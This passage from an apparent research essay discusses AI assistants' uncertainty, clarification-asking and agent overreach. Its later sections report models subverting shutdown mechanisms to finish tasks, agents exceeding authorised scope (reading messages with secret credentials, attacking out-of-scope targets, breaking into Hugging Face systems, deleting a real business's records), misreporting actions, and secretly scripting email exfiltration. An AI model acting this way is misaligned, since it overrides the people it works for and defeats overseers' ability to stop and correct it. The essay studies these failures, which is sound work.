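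This is good evidence that a machine can be more helpful if it stays uncertain about a person's goal, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. But it isn't evidence that assistance games beat reinforcement learning from human feedback, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run a full version of that method. They thought annotators would find it too hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

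The experiment also doesn't test catastrophic mistakes. A misplaced block loses 1 point and either player can remove it, and the game has no off switch. If we ignore effects on later moves, the assistant gains on average by placing a block whenever it is more than 50% sure that the block is right. If a mistake lost 1,000 points, it would have to be 99.9% sure, and these results are little evidence of whether its probabilities are accurate at that level. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right.

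Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train language models in this way. One model would play a person with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to give a false impression of success. But the collection of tasks would act as the prior and the judge's verdict as a proxy reward, so errors in either could bring back the problems discussed earlier.

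### Whether models ask

In theory, an uncertain machine asks when the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking, but existing language models often don't. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognise that a question was ambiguous, but they rarely asked for clarification when they simply had to respond to it. Retrieved documents made their answers more accurate but also made the models less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The models seem to have some form of doubt that doesn't control what they do.

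Instructions alone don't fix this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports experiments in which models told to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Li and colleagues therefore train models with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches a model when to ask. The other measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes after the person replies, which teaches it what to ask.

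*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) comes close to the theory. It treats a person's reply as evidence in a Bayesian update and values a question by how far the reply shifts the model's belief towards the person's true goal. But this measure leaves out the stakes. In the dam example, asking a reliable resident about the valley shifts the agent's belief towards the truth by only about 1 percentage point on average, because the agent was already 99.5% sure. Asking whether to paint the sluice gates green or grey might shift it by 50 points. Yet the first answer is worth 5 to the residents and the second almost nothing.

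Asking for clarification also seems to help agents finish tasks more than it helps them avoid harm. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates what would happen if agents received the information they requested. When the goal was unclear, success rose by 15.3 percentage points, but agents violated constraints almost as often as before. One likely reason is that an agent that doesn't suspect a constraint won't ask about it. The benefit also depended on the program running the model. With clarification, one such program went from 2.3 points behind another to 6.4 points ahead.

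Training can help a model ask questions more efficiently. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. It learned to favour relevant questions that a user could answer. However, the users were simulated, and the model asked all its questions before starting work, whereas a real agent may discover halfway through that it needs to ask.

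Asking few clarifying questions isn't necessarily a flaw in a model. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) finds that people seldom ask directly about ambiguous wording either, often because the speaker has left out details that don't affect the task. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and go ahead, and agents that show no sign of noticing missing information. Going ahead on a stated assumption is often reasonable when writing a report that the user can discard, but not when sending an email.

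A direct test of the theory would separately vary the ambiguity, the stakes and the burden of asking. *LHAW* (2026) does part of this by changing how burdensome an agent believes it is to ask. A test would also have to check whether the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that when it is 99% sure of a user's wishes, it is right 99% of the time. Calibration is hardest to check when the agent is almost certain, which is also when it matters most. A calibrated agent that is 99.95% sure will be wrong about once in 2,000 cases, so researchers would need about 20,000 cases to see ten mistakes.

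### Rules that developers write

Developers also try to make models cautious through written rules. In the October 2025 version of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Like the theory, these rules leave the model to judge when a question is worthwhile, but they give no formula for deciding.

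OpenAI also uses a more specific rule. A confirmation policy tells its agents when they must stop and get the user's approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this policy on Astra, released in September 2026, and on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks had deliberately ambiguous instructions, but each had a safe way to finish. The table shows how often the agents produced unintended outcomes:

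| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate and worked best on transactions, which it specifically covers. It made much less difference to Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be careful with consequential actions. Even with the policy, about one in thirty of these difficult tests went wrong.

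Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of the constitution that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. Its first requirement is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's *Being Broadly Safe* explains that this means not actively undermining people with the proper authority who, for instance, tell the model to stop, but that it doesn't require blind obedience.

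This is closer to a shutdown rule than to the off-switch game, because the reason to stop isn't supposed to weaken as the model becomes surer of what people want. But developers teach models such principles through training, so no theorem guarantees that a model will follow them. OpenAI, for example, teaches its models the Model Spec by having them work through many examples.

### Missing doubt, disregard or a false belief

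An agent may overstep because it never considered that people might object. It may also know that they object and go ahead anyway, or it may misunderstand its situation, for example by mistaking a real system for part of an exercise. Clear instructions should help in the first case but may do little in the other two.

In shutdown tests, models' behavior looks more like disregard for what people want than uncertainty about it. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Schlatter and colleagues found in 2025 that several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Confusion about whether the task or the shutdown instruction took priority doesn't explain the results well, because most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in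 the system prompt, which normally outranks the user's requests.

Everyday overreach looks more like a lack of doubt about what the user wants. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour by coding agents mainly to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that actions are allowed unless clearly prohibited. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from its own staff, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used a secret credential to read messages without asking. An agent that gave reasonable weight to the chance that the user would object would have asked first.

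Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is mixed. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which it could attack simulated targets outside its assignment. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Astra did show some doubt, however. In a subset of runs where such behaviour was more likely, it always considered the limits of its assignment in its written reasoning, but still often exceeded them. It often tried to ask for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it sometimes judged an action to be out of bounds and took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In Neth's terms, the agent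 treated permission as information it could do without rather than a decision it had to accept.

The institute's exercises ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra often suspected that they were simulated, so it might act differently in a real system. The results still complicate the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, because Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Apparently, a model can get better at staying within scope on most kinds of task while getting worse on one of the most dangerous.

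Some agents have also overstepped outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the models had reduced safeguards and took actions that conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Russell says that people asked the agents to do well in an exam, so the agents went to steal information that would help. He attributes this kind of failure to machines with fixed objectives, although the incident alone doesn't show how the models represented their goal.

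Other incidents seem to involve false beliefs. During a misconfigured test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to that of its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Preventing this required uncertainty about whether the target was fictional, because even exact knowledge of what people wanted done to the fictional company would not have been enough.

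OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking for permission and failed to describe accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication. The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Training that rewards finishing a task can make a model less likely to stop and ask, even if it understands the request.

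A more recent case fits none of these explanations neatly. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure. The behaviour is hard to explain as uncertainty about whether the user would approve.

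Some companies are restricting their AI agents without waiting for an explanation of the agents' behaviour. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks now limit which systems their agents can reach and how long they can run, keep passwords away from them, and are reviewing how to shut them down in an emergency. These limits can contain an agent whatever the reason for its behaviour, as long as it can't get around them.
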